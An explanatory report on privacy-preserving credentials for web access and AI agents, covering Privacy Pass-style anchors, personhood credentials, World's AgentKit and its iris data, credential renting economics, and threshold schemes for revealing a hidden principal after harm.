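The Moderator learns neither $i$ nor $e$. General-purpose proofs of this kind are often slow, so Mozilla expects to use faster ones designed for the signatures involved.

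The proof hides Ana's Anchor only among those on the list, so a list with one name reveals it. A dishonest Moderator could also vary the list, asking first for an endorsement from Anchors 1 to 10 and then, if Ana had none, from Anchors 11 to 20. If Ana held endorsements from only one Anchor, five such questions would be enough to identify it. To prevent this, browsers need a way to confirm that everyone sees the same list, such as a public log.

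Schlesinger and colleagues also suggest that browser makers could refuse to use an Anchor's endorsements until enough people hold them. This would stop a tiny Anchor from exposing its few customers. It would also give browser makers some control over which Anchors can get started, even though the system is meant to avoid gatekeepers.

### What hiding the issuer costs

If a Moderator can't tell Anchors apart, it has to give all their users the same starting access. Suppose it trusts a bank that checks passports and a forum that asks only for an email address. It might want to allow the bank's customers 500 requests and the forum's members 20, but anyone who made a 21st request would reveal that they came from the bank. Mozilla therefore expects Moderators to set the starting limit to suit their weakest Anchor, which here means 20 requests for everyone. People can earn more access afterwards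 through good behaviour.

This gives the Moderator a reason to drop the forum. The Moderator could then be more generous to the bank's customers, but people without a bank account would have one fewer way to get access.

Hiding the issuer also makes careless or dishonest Anchors harder to catch. Suppose an attacker gets $E$ endorsements and can make $X$ requests with each resulting credential before the Moderator cuts it off. The attacker's total access is

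$$X \times E$$

Five endorsements at 100 requests each allow 500 requests. If the forum carelessly issues 1,000 endorsements, the total rises to 100,000. The Moderator would notice the surge but would know only that one or more of its 20 Anchors was responsible.

Mozilla proposes measuring abuse for each Anchor with a system such as Prio, which combines encrypted reports from many people without exposing any individual report. In a simplified version, Ana's browser adds 1 to the newspaper's count using arithmetic that wraps back to 0 at 101. It could send 58 to one server and 44 to another, because $58 + 44 = 102$, which wraps to 1. On its own, each number looks random. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and only the two servers' combined totals reveal the count. The browser would also send a 0, split the same way, for each of the other 19 Anchors, so that neither server could tell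 which count the browser had increased.

The servers must not collude, and an attacker must not be able to blame its own abuse on a rival Anchor. Schlesinger and colleagues have yet to provide the details, leaving their section on feedback as a "TODO". Mozilla expects that without feedback, sites will stick to Anchors they already trust, which could create "a new form of gatekeeper".

The formula also helps explain why a few Moderators may come to serve many sites. An attacker who can get 5 endorsements accepted at each of ten sites can make 5,000 requests in total if the sites set their limits separately, but only 500 if they share a Moderator. A large Moderator also sees more behaviour, so it can make better decisions. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage of scale remains a risk.

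### Anonymous credentials for bots

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply MoLE to crawlers and other automated clients. They worry that if every bot has to identify itself, sites could discriminate against particular bots. Under their proposal, a bot's operator shows an Anchor that it meets some condition, such as being a registered company, holding a domain name or having paid $100. The bot can then prove to a site that the Anchor has approved it, without revealing which of the Anchor's customers it is.

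A crawler may visit thousands of sites, so getting a fresh endorsement for each would be inconvenient. Rescorla and Barnes let it use one endorsement with many Moderators, but only once with each per time period. To enforce this limit, the crawler's proof includes a nullifier that depends on the Moderator's domain name and the period. As with ARC's tags, a match occurs only if the crawler tries the same Moderator again in the same period. Rescorla and Barnes note that MoLE's corresponding nullifier does not appear to include the Moderator's identity, which might prevent this kind of reuse.

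Unlike PACT, the scheme normally reveals the Anchor, though hiding it is an option. A site can therefore set different limits for different Anchors and notice when one keeps approving abusive bots. Revealing the Anchor also makes the anonymity set smaller, which is probably acceptable for a company's crawler but less so for an agent running Ana's errands.

Rescorla and Barnes are unusually clear about what anonymity rules out:

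| What a site may want to do | With anonymous bots |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests from one bot | Yes |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as joining a payment scheme | Yes, if an Anchor checks the condition |
| Give bots different content from people | Possibly, if separate Anchors vouch for bots and people |
| Allow or ban a particular bot by name | No |
| Audit what a particular bot has done | No |
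| Authenticate services that work for the site | No |

A site could approximate an allow list or a deny list by using many Anchors with very narrow policies. But an Anchor with only one customer effectively identifies that customer, so the scheme becomes less private as the lists become more precise.

The losses are intentional, but they weaken accountability. If an anonymous bot harms a site, even the site and the Anchor together can't use the credential to identify the customer responsible. The credential may still be enough for the clinic, which mainly wants to prevent a flood of bookings, but it would not help the landlord recover money from someone who broke a contract.

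Anonymity also makes some abuse harder to detect, including bulk testing of stolen passwords. If an Anchor's checks are easy to pass, one operator can register several times and multiply its allowance. Rescorla and Barnes say their proposal has not yet had significant security analysis.

They would like bots to need relatively few credentials, which is easiest if there are few Anchors. They compare this with website certificates, where a small number of issuers serve millions of sites. A large hosting network could also act as its own Anchor, but if it refused a bot, the bot might lose access to every site on that network. Many Anchors could be just as convenient if sites agreed on a few common policies, though it is unclear who would get them to agree.

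### How an optional token becomes compulsory

PACT's critics accept much of the cryptography but think the companies have put off the harder question of who gets to issue tokens. The MoLE draft has since answered part of that question by letting each Moderator choose its own Anchors. It does not create an independent body to hear appeals from an Anchor that Moderators reject or from a person no Anchor will endorse.

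The critics' most persuasive argument is that tokens could become compulsory even if nobody decides to require them. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors, 900 honest and 100 abusive, and no abusive visitor can get a token. If 10 per cent of the honest visitors have tokens, about 11 per cent of the 910 visitors without one are abusive. If that share rises to 90 per cent, only 190 visitors lack a token, and about 53 per cent of them are abusive. Each site would then have a sensible reason to give visitors without tokens more puzzles or block them, and the honest people among them might eventually find much of the web closed to them, even though they had done nothing differently.

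Some useful visitors would be especially likely to lack tokens. Web archives, security researchers and people who measure the internet use automated tools that have no newspaper subscription. Simple news-feed readers and small browsers may not support the protocol. Users of Tor, a network that hides where visitors connect from, may avoid the kinds of accounts that Anchors rely on.

Critics also expect people to sell tokens. Ana could sell an endorsement to a stranger, and the newspaper could not trace how the stranger used it. Tying endorsements to approved hardware could stop such sales, but it would bring back the problems of Web Environment Integrity.

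Cloudflare concedes that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties", and that a system that now shows someone solved a CAPTCHA could later require an Apple or Google account. Cloudflare still wants to continue the work because sites are already demanding logins and blocking shared connections, and it expects this to get worse. An explicit request for proof at least lets users see what a site is requesting, and their browsers can help them refuse, whereas sites collect device fingerprints without asking.

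Mozilla makes a similar case. A VPN provider could vouch for its subscribers, who currently lose access when a site blocks an address they share. Privacy Pass began in 2018 as a way to spare Tor users from CAPTCHAs. Mozilla says people without endorsements would get "today's experience", because sites could still offer them a CAPTCHA or a login.

That last reply is weaker than it looks. Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, which gives sites less reason to keep offering them. If sites drop them, people without tokens may have to identify themselves by logging in. The other replies are stronger because they compare PACT with what sites already do rather than with an ideal web.

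Anonymous Bot Authentication might solve the problem for archives and researchers. An Anchor could vouch for non-profit crawlers, and sites that accepted it could not single out an archive they disliked. But someone would have to run that Anchor and persuade thousands of sites to trust it.

### The open-access test

Cloudflare says any future method of controlling access should let anyone in the world build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. It says "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

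Web Environment Integrity could easily have failed this test, and so would Apple's tokens if sites stopped accepting anything else. PACT can pass it, because the newspaper can endorse Ana whatever device she uses. But the design also lets a phone manufacturer act as an Anchor, and lets a Moderator accept only phone manufacturers. Whether PACT passes will therefore depend on what thousands of sites choose, and Cloudflare doesn't say who would apply the test or who could stop PACT if it failed.

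The test also protects people who build their own software better than people who have few established accounts. Someone with a home-made browser and a bank account would do well under PACT. Someone with an ordinary phone but no subscription, bank account or established online history might struggle to find an Anchor, even if sites accepted their device. A fuller test would check whether such a person could get access without giving their name.

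### PACT and MoLE at the end of 2026

PACT still appears to be in development as of December 2026. The Next Web reported that the companies announced no deployment date in June, and *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) confirmed at the end of July that sites could not yet use it. Mozilla says that many details remain to be worked out and that the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

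The workshop participants planned to seek wider feedback at a side meeting during the IETF's July meeting in Vienna. The IETF has created a mailing list for MoLE, but not as part of a working group. The W3C calendar showed tentative meetings of the Anti-Fraud Community Group until 20 November. The MoLE architecture draft, dated 6 July, and Anonymous Bot Authentication are both individual proposals with no formal standing. No later version of the architecture draft seems to have appeared, and it will expire on 7 January 2027 unless its authors renew it.

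## How can one person be kept from posing as a thousand?

Under PACT, a person with five subscriptions may be able to collect five sets of endorsements. A site that accepts them can't tell whether two of its visitors are the same person. This may not matter much to a clinic that only wants to slow down a flood of bookings, but it matters more when a site gives out something limited, such as a landlord's twelve viewing slots or one free trial per customer.

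Knowing that a human is behind each agent does little to stop one person from posing as many, because one person can run any number of agents. If a site allows each agent $L$ requests a day, a person with $m$ agents can make $m \times L$ requests a day. With a limit of 10, a person with 1,000 agents can make 10,000 requests a day, all of which have a human behind them.

Charging for access doesn't fix this either. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer gives the example of ticket sales, where agents that can pay may buy up the tickets. The seller has to count people to share them out fairly.

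### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way to count people without identifying them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oxford, set two requirements:

- **Credential limits:** an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity:** the holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link these pseudonyms to each other or trace them to the holder, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

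A common way to make such pseudonyms is to calculate

$$p = H(s, \text{site})$$

where $s$ is a secret in the credential and $H$ is a hash function. Ana's software sends $p$ to the clinic with a zero-knowledge proof that $s$ belongs to a valid credential. Whenever she returns, the clinic sees the same $p$, so it can give her one account and hold her to one limit. The landlord sees a value that looks unrelated.

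The clinic can therefore link Ana's visits to one another, which it couldn't do with single-use tokens. In exchange, it can ban someone who breaks its rules and be fairly sure they won't come back under a new name. This is hard on anyone banned by mistake, who can't start again with a new account.

The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass convincingly for a person offline or to break modern cryptography. An issuer might ask people to appear in person or show a physical document. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, and cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing system.

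These protections stop an AI system from obtaining a credential by itself, but they don't stop a person from handing one over. Ana may want to give hers to her agent so it can book appointments. The clinic can then no longer tell from the credential whether it is dealing with a person or an AI, but it can still tell that a person obtained the credential and count everything done with it against one limit.

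The limit also applies separately to each issuer. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single organisation controls access. If the clinic accepts four, a determined person could get a credential from each and make 40 requests instead of 10. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a monopoly, since 40 is still far fewer than 10,000.

### Adding evidence from other people

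A personhood credential doesn't show whether its holder is trustworthy. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds "verifiable relationship credentials", which people issue to each other to record reputation and real-world interactions. A trusted authority still issues the personhood credential, which attests to the holder's uniqueness and basic attributes such as age.

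For example, Ana's previous landlord could give her a relationship credential confirming that she paid her rent. Her agent could then prove to a new landlord that she is one person and that another real person has vouched for her as a tenant, without naming Ana or the previous landlord.

Choudhuri and colleagues define security using "ideal functionalities", which are imaginary, perfectly trustworthy parties that do the job. In this standard method, cryptographers show that a real protocol protects people about as well as such a party would. Their definitions cover resistance to one person posing as many, authenticated personhood, and unlinkability across contexts. They also give efficient constructions that combine both kinds of credential with zero-knowledge proofs.

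The framework clarifies what a proof of personhood should guarantee, but the guarantee still depends on correct inputs. If an authority issues two personhood credentials to the same person, the cryptography will protect both. It also can't show that Ana's referee was ever her landlord.

### How World's AgentKit works

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity network co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Pico (2026), in *Human-Verified Agent Email*, dates the launch of its AgentKit to 17 March 2026. AgentKit lets a person register one or many agents under a single World ID, as Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. If Ana used it, the process would go like this:

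1. She visits an Orb, a device that scans her irises to check that she has not registered before. The World App on her phone then holds her World ID.
2. Her agent creates a wallet, which is a key pair of the kind people use for cryptocurrency. Ana enters the wallet's address in a registration tool and scans a QR code with the World App.
3. The app makes a zero-knowledge proof that she has a World ID. AgentBook, a program on a public blockchain, records the wallet's address alongside an anonymous identifier for her.
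4. When the agent later contacts a service, the service replies with a challenge that includes its own web address, the time and a one-time number.
5. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's private key and sends the request again with the signature.
6. The service checks that the challenge is still fresh, works out which wallet signed it, and looks up that wallet in AgentBook to get Ana's identifier.
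7. The service checks how many requests it has already counted against that identifier.

Exa's *World AgentKit* describes how a search company uses the counter. Exa gives each verified human 100 free searches a month, however many agents they have. It counts requests for page contents separately, with another 100 free. Once Ana has used her allowance, her agents can carry on by paying in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The limit therefore applies only to free searches, and an abuser with enough money can pay for as many more as they like.

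Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes a looser arrangement. Browserbase rents out browsers for agents to use. An agent that pays and has a valid proof gets a browser that bot-detection companies recognise, while one that only pays still gets a standard browser.

Even with a flawless iris scan, a per-person limit can also fail because of a bug in the code that enforces it. Pico's email service gives each human three free emails, but its published code reads the counter before sending an email and updates it afterwards. If an agent sent twenty emails at the same moment, the service might read a count of zero each time and send them all for free. This bug is easy to fix.

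Pico notes that AgentKit proves human authorisation but not how the agent behaves. Even "authorisation" may be too strong a word, because registering a wallet doesn't define what the agent may do with it. To limit her agent to a £300 deposit, Ana would still need a signed mandate.

### Five hundred hats

World demonstrated the system by giving away 500 "Human in the Loop" hats, limited to one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount code and completed the orders. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*, buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and creating extra agents did not let anyone claim extra hats.

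bykamo, in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, describes one of these purchases. The buyer, a developer in Kyoto, registered an agent's wallet and received a code that took 100 per cent off a $100 hat. The code seemed to be fixed for each person, so requesting it again would not have produced a second discount.

The demonstration is good evidence that the limit works against someone who creates more agents, but much weaker evidence that 500 different people wanted hats. A collector could have asked nine friends to register wallets and forward the hats, and every check would have passed.

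### Does every service see the same identifier?

With an ordinary World ID, each service gets a different nullifier, which World's code documentation defines as a value derived from the user, the service and the action. An older developer guide, Worldcoin's *World ID*, says that applications can't link a person's nullifiers even if they collude. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that World ID 4.0, released on 17 April 2026, uses single-use nullifiers to prevent correlation between sites.

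AgentKit appears to give every service the same identifier for a given person. Ana proves that she has a World ID only once, when she registers her agent's wallet, and AgentBook stores the result. Any service that looks up the wallet gets that result. In Pico's code, the lookup takes the wallet's address and the name of the blockchain, but nothing that identifies the service. This is an inference from AgentKit's beta version. Version 1.0, which World has tied to World ID 4.0, may work differently.

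If the inference is right, the clinic and the landlord can compare identifiers and see that they dealt with the same person. Ana can't avoid this by giving each errand its own wallet, because AgentBook lists all her wallets under one identifier. The services don't need to cooperate, since anyone can read a public blockchain.

Payments make the problem worse. Browserbase points out that the same wallet can be used to pay for a session and to prove that a human is behind it. USDC payments also appear on a public blockchain, so a stranger could combine the two records and see which services Ana's agents had paid. The zero-knowledge proof would hide her name only until she told it to one of those services.

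bykamo noticed that the discount code for a hat ended in the same eight characters as the buyer's identifier in AgentBook. Each character has 16 possible values, so the chance of a coincidence is about one in 4.3 billion ($16^8$). bykamo took the match as a sign that cryptography enforces the one-hat limit. But a shop also needs a name and address to deliver a hat, so if it kept the discount code with the order, it could search AgentBook for the matching identifier and find every other wallet that customer had registered.

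Giving each person a separate identifier, or nullifier, for each service would prevent their activity from being linked across services. IPTF, which publishes privacy designs for the Ethereum blockchain, describes the choice as one of scope, meaning which services and what period one nullifier covers. A scope that covers every service allows people's activity to be linked, while one that is too narrow, such as a scope that changes every minute, lets them start again under a new identifier too often.

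Adopting this in AgentKit would make agents less convenient. Ana's phone holds the secret behind her World ID, so her agent would need a new proof from the phone whenever it used a service for the first time. Giving the agent its own secret would avoid this, but somebody could steal that secret.

### Regulators and the iris data

The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* lists Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea among the places where World has had trouble with the authorities. Kenya suspended World's sign-ups in August 2023. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered a halt of up to three months, after complaints that World had scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. Portugal's regulator ordered a 90-day halt later that month.

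Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World in May 2024 to stop scanning irises and faces there. The commissioner found that World collected more data than it needed and that keeping the data for up to ten years was excessive. South Korea fined World's foundation and Tools for Humanity, the company that develops its technology, a total of about 1.1 billion won that September. It found that they had not properly told people why they were collecting iris data or that they were sending it abroad.

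The Spanish and Portuguese orders were temporary, and the EU case then depended on Bavaria's regulator, which leads the EU's oversight of World. In December 2024 the regulator ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complied with EU law and to erase some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed. It said it had already deleted its old iris codes, which are numerical summaries of the scans, and had begun splitting each code between several organisations so that none of them could read it. World argues that this makes the data anonymous.

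Kenya's High Court went further in May 2025 and ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. The court found that World had not adequately assessed the risks and had got people's consent by offering them cryptocurrency.

A more careful company could avoid some of these failings, such as scanning minors. Deletion is a harder problem for any biometric issuer. To stop Ana from registering twice, World has to keep something it can compare with her eyes. If it erases every trace of her, she can return to an Orb and get a second World ID. Splitting the code between organisations protects it from a thief who breaks into one of them, but together they can still recognise her, which they must do to block a second registration.

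### Documents, friends and mistakes

An issuer can also check government documents. Self, an identity app, registers agents this way on the Celo blockchain. According to its instructions, the user scans a passport's chip with a phone, which then makes a zero-knowledge proof so that no passport data leaves the device. Another option is social vouching, in which existing members of a network confirm that a newcomer is real and has not joined before.

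Each method leaves out different people and makes different mistakes:

| Issuer relies on | Who may be left out | How one person may get several credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scans | People far from an Orb, unable to give a usable scan or unwilling to try | The system fails to recognise someone it has scanned before |
| Government documents | People without a suitable passport, including many refugees | The person has two nationalities, or an official issues a false document |
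| Social vouching | Newcomers and people with few connections | Friends vouch for people who do not exist |

As a biometric system grows, it becomes more likely to reject a newcomer by mistake, because it compares each newcomer with everyone already registered. Pico reports that Orbs have verified about 18 million people. If the chance of wrongly matching two different people is $f$, a newcomer's chance of being turned away as a duplicate is roughly $18{,}000{,}000 \times f$. To keep that below one in 1,000, the system can make no more than about one false match in 18 billion comparisons. If it requires closer matches to achieve this, it will miss more of the people who are trying to register twice.

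An issuer that identifies people by passport number is unlikely to mistake one person for another, because two people rarely share a number. But a renewed passport usually has a new number, so the issuer might give the same person a second credential. Using the name and date of birth instead would avoid this, but the issuer would turn away some people who share both with someone who already has a credential.

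Social vouching requires no biometric scan or government ID. An attacker can invent a thousand people who all vouch for each other, so detecting them means looking for groups with few links to everyone else. A family that has just arrived in a country may also have few outside links and so be mistaken for a fake group.

Besides its difficulty with accuracy, World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The engineer DefiLlama interviewed says future versions of AgentKit will accept other evidence, including passports with chips, which would let in people who can't reach an Orb or don't want to use one. But someone could then register once with a passport and once with an iris unless World linked the two, and linking them would attach a legal identity to a biometric record.

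Documents raise another privacy problem, because a government knows what is in its citizens' passports. If an issuer calculated each nullifier as a plain hash of that information, the government could work out which accounts belonged to which citizens. *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers adding to the hash a secret that only a server knows. The server has to refuse repeat requests, because otherwise a government could pose as Ana, obtain her nullifier and look for her account.

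The server would then see everyone's documents and could link them to accounts itself. To avoid this, IPTF describes having a committee of servers perform the calculation on a blinded input that none of them can read. But if the committee changes its key, the nullifiers can change too, and people a service has banned may be able to return.

### Renting a person

None of these checks can detect whether the person who got a credential is the one who benefits from it. AgentKit makes lending a credential particularly easy. Ana can enter a stranger's wallet address instead of her own agent's and scan the QR code, without handing over her phone or her World ID. The stranger's software will then count as hers. If a service bans the human behind the wallet, the ban falls on Ana.

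A thief needs only the wallet's private key. bykamo kept the key in a computer file, so malware that copied the file could have used up the owner's allowance. Self registers an agent with a token that nobody can transfer to another wallet, but anyone who copies the agent's private key can sign as the agent without moving the token. Celo's *Self Agent ID* tells developers to export that key and store it securely.

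To see what renting might cost an abuser, suppose that a site allows each person 10 requests a day and that people rent out their credentials for $2 a day. Both numbers are invented. An abuser who wants to make 10,000 requests needs 1,000 credentials and pays $2,000 a day. In general, if $p$ is the daily rent, $L$ is the limit per person and $R$ is the number of requests, the cost is

$$C = \frac{pR}{L}$$

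Each request here costs 20 cents. That would make spam unprofitable for most spammers, who may earn far less than a cent from each message, but it would hardly deter a ticket tout who makes $50 on every resale. A personhood credential is therefore better at stopping high-volume abuse that earns little per request than at protecting valuable things, which are often what people most want to share fairly.

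The price could also be much lower. If the same credential works at 50 sites, each with its own limit, $2 buys 500 requests at 0.4 cents each. An abuser might also be able to pay once instead of daily. If people sold permanent wallet registrations for $20 each, 1,000 of them would cost $20,000, or about $55 a day over a year.

The simplest defence is a lower limit. At two requests per person per day, the abuser's bill rises to $10,000. This doesn't reduce privacy, but it also limits honest people to two requests a day.

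Registrations that expire would make permanent sales harder. If Ana had to confirm each wallet every week, a buyer would have to find her and pay her again each time. She would lose little privacy as long as the confirmations stayed off the public blockchain, where they would show when she was active.

A site could instead ask for a fresh face or iris scan before each important request. Sellers would have to be available for each scan, so they would probably charge much more than $2. But people would have to give biometric data far more often, and Ana's agent couldn't buy a ticket while she was asleep. The scan also wouldn't stop a seller who was willing to stay available all day.

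Sites could also share limits and bans. A rented credential would then allow only 10 requests across all the sites, and anyone who rented theirs out would risk losing access to every site. The easiest way to share either is to give each person one identifier that all the sites recognise, but the sites could then use it to track people. A hidden balance, like the one in Anonymous Credit Tokens, could enforce a shared limit without that identifier, but all the sites would have to accept credits from the same issuer.

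Account recovery may make renting less attractive without exposing anyone. World ID 4.0 lets people replace their keys and recover their accounts, which is mainly useful after a theft. It could also let someone rent out an account, collect the money and take the account back. If half of the owners did this before the abuser had made any requests, the abuser would have to pay for 2,000 credentials to get 1,000 that worked, doubling the daily bill to $4,000. Account recovery wouldn't help with a rented AgentKit wallet unless the owner could also cancel the wallet's registration.

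## Can a hidden principal be found after harm is done?

A landlord who has lost money to a fraudulent tenant gains little from banning the pseudonym behind the tenant's agent, especially if the fraudster rented that pseudonym for $2. Whether an anonymous person can be held accountable for an agent depends on what they stand to lose, which might be their access, a deposit or their anonymity.

### Access, deposits and names

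Loss of access works best against abuse that benefits the abuser only when repeated. If the clinic stops renewing the credits used to make a flood of false bookings, the bookings stop, and nobody needs to know who made them. But someone who has already taken what they wanted has no reason to come back, so a ban hardly affects them.

A deposit can also compensate the victim, as Ramil and colleagues intended when they proposed collateral. Suppose a missed appointment costs the clinic £60. Ana's agent could lock £60 with an escrow service before booking, and the clinic would receive it if nobody turned up. The clinic wouldn't need her name if the payment method were private enough.

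Deterrence takes more money than compensation. If someone gains $g$ by breaking the rules and loses the deposit $D$ with probability $q$, the deposit deters them only if

$$qD > g$$

To deter someone who gains £50 by cheating and loses one dispute in four, a deposit would need to be more than £200. At that rate, Ana's five errands would tie up more than £1,000, which a ticket tout could spare more easily than she could. Somebody also has to settle disputes. If the clinic keeps forfeited deposits, it has a reason to claim that patients never came. The escrow service could give the money to charity instead, but then the clinic would not be compensated for its loss.

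A deposit is also of little use when the harm is much greater than its value. If an agent cheats the landlord out of £5,000 or sends threats to the clinic's receptionist, the victim needs the name of someone to sue or report to the police. Even a name may not be enough, since that person may have no money, live abroad or have had their agent hijacked.

### From group signatures to trustees

Governed disclosure lets named parties reveal a hidden principal under set rules. The idea goes back to group signatures, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf, and anyone can check that some member signed it. If there is a dispute, the signature can be "opened" to reveal which member signed.

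Group signatures usually have a group manager who can open a signature, which means identifying who signed it. For AI agents, the group might be everyone who holds a credential from a particular issuer. The manager is the weak point, because a manager who can open one signature can open all of them, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Later designs separated the power to issue credentials from the power to open them. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an anonymous credential system with optional "anonymity revocation", the usual term for revealing a hidden holder. A threshold scheme goes further and divides the power to open among several trustees. With five trustees, any three of whom can act together, it might work like this:

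1. The trustees jointly create a public key $Y = xG$, where $G$ is a public point on an elliptic curve. Each trustee holds a share of the secret key $x$, and nobody holds the whole key.
2. The issuer checks Ana's identity and signs a credential containing $M$, a point that encodes her record number.
3. Before her agent makes an agreement with the landlord, it picks a random number $r$ and encrypts $M$ as

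$$(C_1, C_2) = (rG,\; M + rY)$$

4. The agent gives the landlord this ciphertext and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the agent holds a credential with the issuer's signature on some $M$, and that the ciphertext contains the same $M$.
5. If the landlord later has a claim, he takes the ciphertext to the trustees. Three who agree can recover $M$, and the issuer can look up the person.

Without the proof, an agent could encrypt a stranger's record number, and the landlord would find out only after losing his money. The agent picks a new $r$ each time, so the clinic and the landlord receive ciphertexts that look unrelated.

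The trustees can divide the key with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Here is a tiny example, using remainders after division by 11. Let the secret key be $x = 7$, and hide it in the curve

$$f(z) = 7 + 3z + 4z^2 \bmod 11$$

The five trustees receive $f(1)$ to $f(5)$, which are 3, 7, 8, 6 and 1. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so the first three trustees could calculate

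$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 9 - 21 + 8 = -4$$

which is 7 in this arithmetic. The first two trustees alone would learn nothing. The missing third share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each would give a different key.

In a real opening, the trustees must not pool their shares, because whoever saw all three could then uncover everybody. Instead, each trustee multiplies $C_1$ by its own share and publishes the result $D_i$. Anyone can then calculate

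$$3D_1 - 3D_2 + D_3 = xC_1 = rY$$

and subtract it from $C_2$ to get $M$. This opens one ciphertext and no others. Each trustee should also prove that it used its real share, since otherwise the trustees could produce a false result and blame someone else.

### How much protection three out of five gives

Suppose each trustee would wrongly agree to a request with probability 0.1, and that they decide independently. The probability that at least three agree is

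$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} 0.1^k\, 0.9^{5-k} = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 \approx 0.0086$$

If each of five trustees has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly agreeing to reveal the principal, the chance that at least three do so is about one in 117. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it to one in 100,000, but then any trustee could block a legitimate claim by refusing or going out of business. If each independently fails to help with a proper request 10 per cent of the time, a scheme that needs all five fails 41 per cent of the time. A scheme that needs only three fails less than 1 per cent of the time, which makes it a sensible compromise.

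The trustees also need to remember which requests they have refused. If they judged each attempt afresh, someone who submitted the same bad request 100 times would have about a 58 per cent chance of getting it approved at least once.

The assumption that the trustees are independent is the more serious weakness. If three of them are companies in one country, a single court order can compel all three. The order may be proper, but Ana's protection then depends on one judge instead of three separate decisions. If three trustees use the same key-management software, one flaw could expose all their shares.

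Let $c$ be the probability that a single event of this kind reaches at least three trustees. The probability of a wrongful opening is then roughly

$$c + (1 - c) \times 0.0086$$

If $c$ is 0.05, the result is about 0.058, nearly seven times the original figure. If a breach reaches only two trustees, the attacker needs just one of the other three to agree, and the chance of that is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27 per cent. Adding more trustees from the same country, with the same software, would do little to help. Choosing trustees with different governments, suppliers and reasons to refuse would be better.

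### Verified Human Root Attestation

Trustees can reveal only the identity that the issuer recorded. In many delegation chains, that identity is just an account or a key, which its owner may have shared or lost. Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, proposes putting evidence of a living person at the start of the chain. The attestation records that a named person passed a biometric check, such as a face scan, around the time the chain was created. It has these fields:

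- **Subject:** a reference to the person's identity credential, without the credential itself.
- **Liveness:** the kinds of biometric check, the level of assurance the issuer claims, and the time. It contains no biometric data.
- **Issuance nonce:** a unique number that ties the attestation to the creation of one chain, credential or session.
- **Freshness:** how close in time the biometric check must be to that event.
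- **Quorum:** an optional field for actions that several people must authorise, with a separately signed statement for each person.
- **Revocation:** an address where verifiers can check whether the attestation is still valid.
- **Issuer and signature:** who made the attestation, and a signature over all the other fields.

The attestation, or a cryptographic commitment to it, sits in the first credential of the chain. Every later signature covers it, directly or indirectly, so an agent that removes it breaks the chain. Each handover must also keep a reference through which a verifier can find the original. Before allowing an action, the verifier has to:

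1. find the attestation from the reference;
2. check its signature and confirm that the nonce matches this chain;
3. check that the biometric evidence was fresh and that enough people took part, if the chain needs a quorum;
4. check that nobody has revoked it; and
5. reject the action if any of this fails.

These rules apply only to chains that claim a human root, so a landlord who wants a human root has to insist on it. Revocation also helps Ana, who can cancel one attestation to stop every agent in the chain, at least at services that perform the fourth check.

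Zagarella wants an overseer to be able to confirm "THAT an accountable verified person stands behind an action without learning WHO". Authorised parties can turn the subject reference into a legal identity under disclosure rules that the proposal leaves to each deployment. It does not require trustees, a threshold for how many of them must agree, or a record of disclosures. One company could run the biometric check, keep the list of names and decide alone when to reveal them, and still comply. The quorum field doesn't prevent this, because it counts only the people who authorise an action.

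Zagarella released the first version on 19 July 2026 and a second in August. It is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF and expires on 25 February 2027.

### Does the nonce prevent correlation?

Zagarella says binding each attestation to a nonce "prevents cross-context correlation", because an attestation means something only for the event it names. The nonce does prevent reuse. If someone copies the attestation from Ana's chain into another, the nonces won't match and the verifier will reject it.

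Correlation is a different problem. Suppose Ana authorises her agent once in the morning and it runs all five errands. Every credential it presents must lead back to the same attestation, so the clinic, the landlord and the rival employer each see the same nonce, signature and subject reference. If they compare records, they can tell that one person made all three requests. The claim is wrong for any chain that reaches more than one service, as most chains are presumably meant to do.

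Ana could start a separate chain for each errand. This would help only if the issuer also gave her a different subject reference each time, which Zagarella does not require. She might also have to scan her face five times. The freshness rule seems to let an issuer base several attestations on one scan, but then all would carry the time of that scan. If the issuer recorded it to the second, two services could match them by the time alone.

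The revocation check can also let the issuer track Ana. If each verifier asks the issuer about her attestation before each action, the issuer can record where her agent went and when. Issuers could avoid this by publishing one list of revoked attestations for verifiers to download in full.

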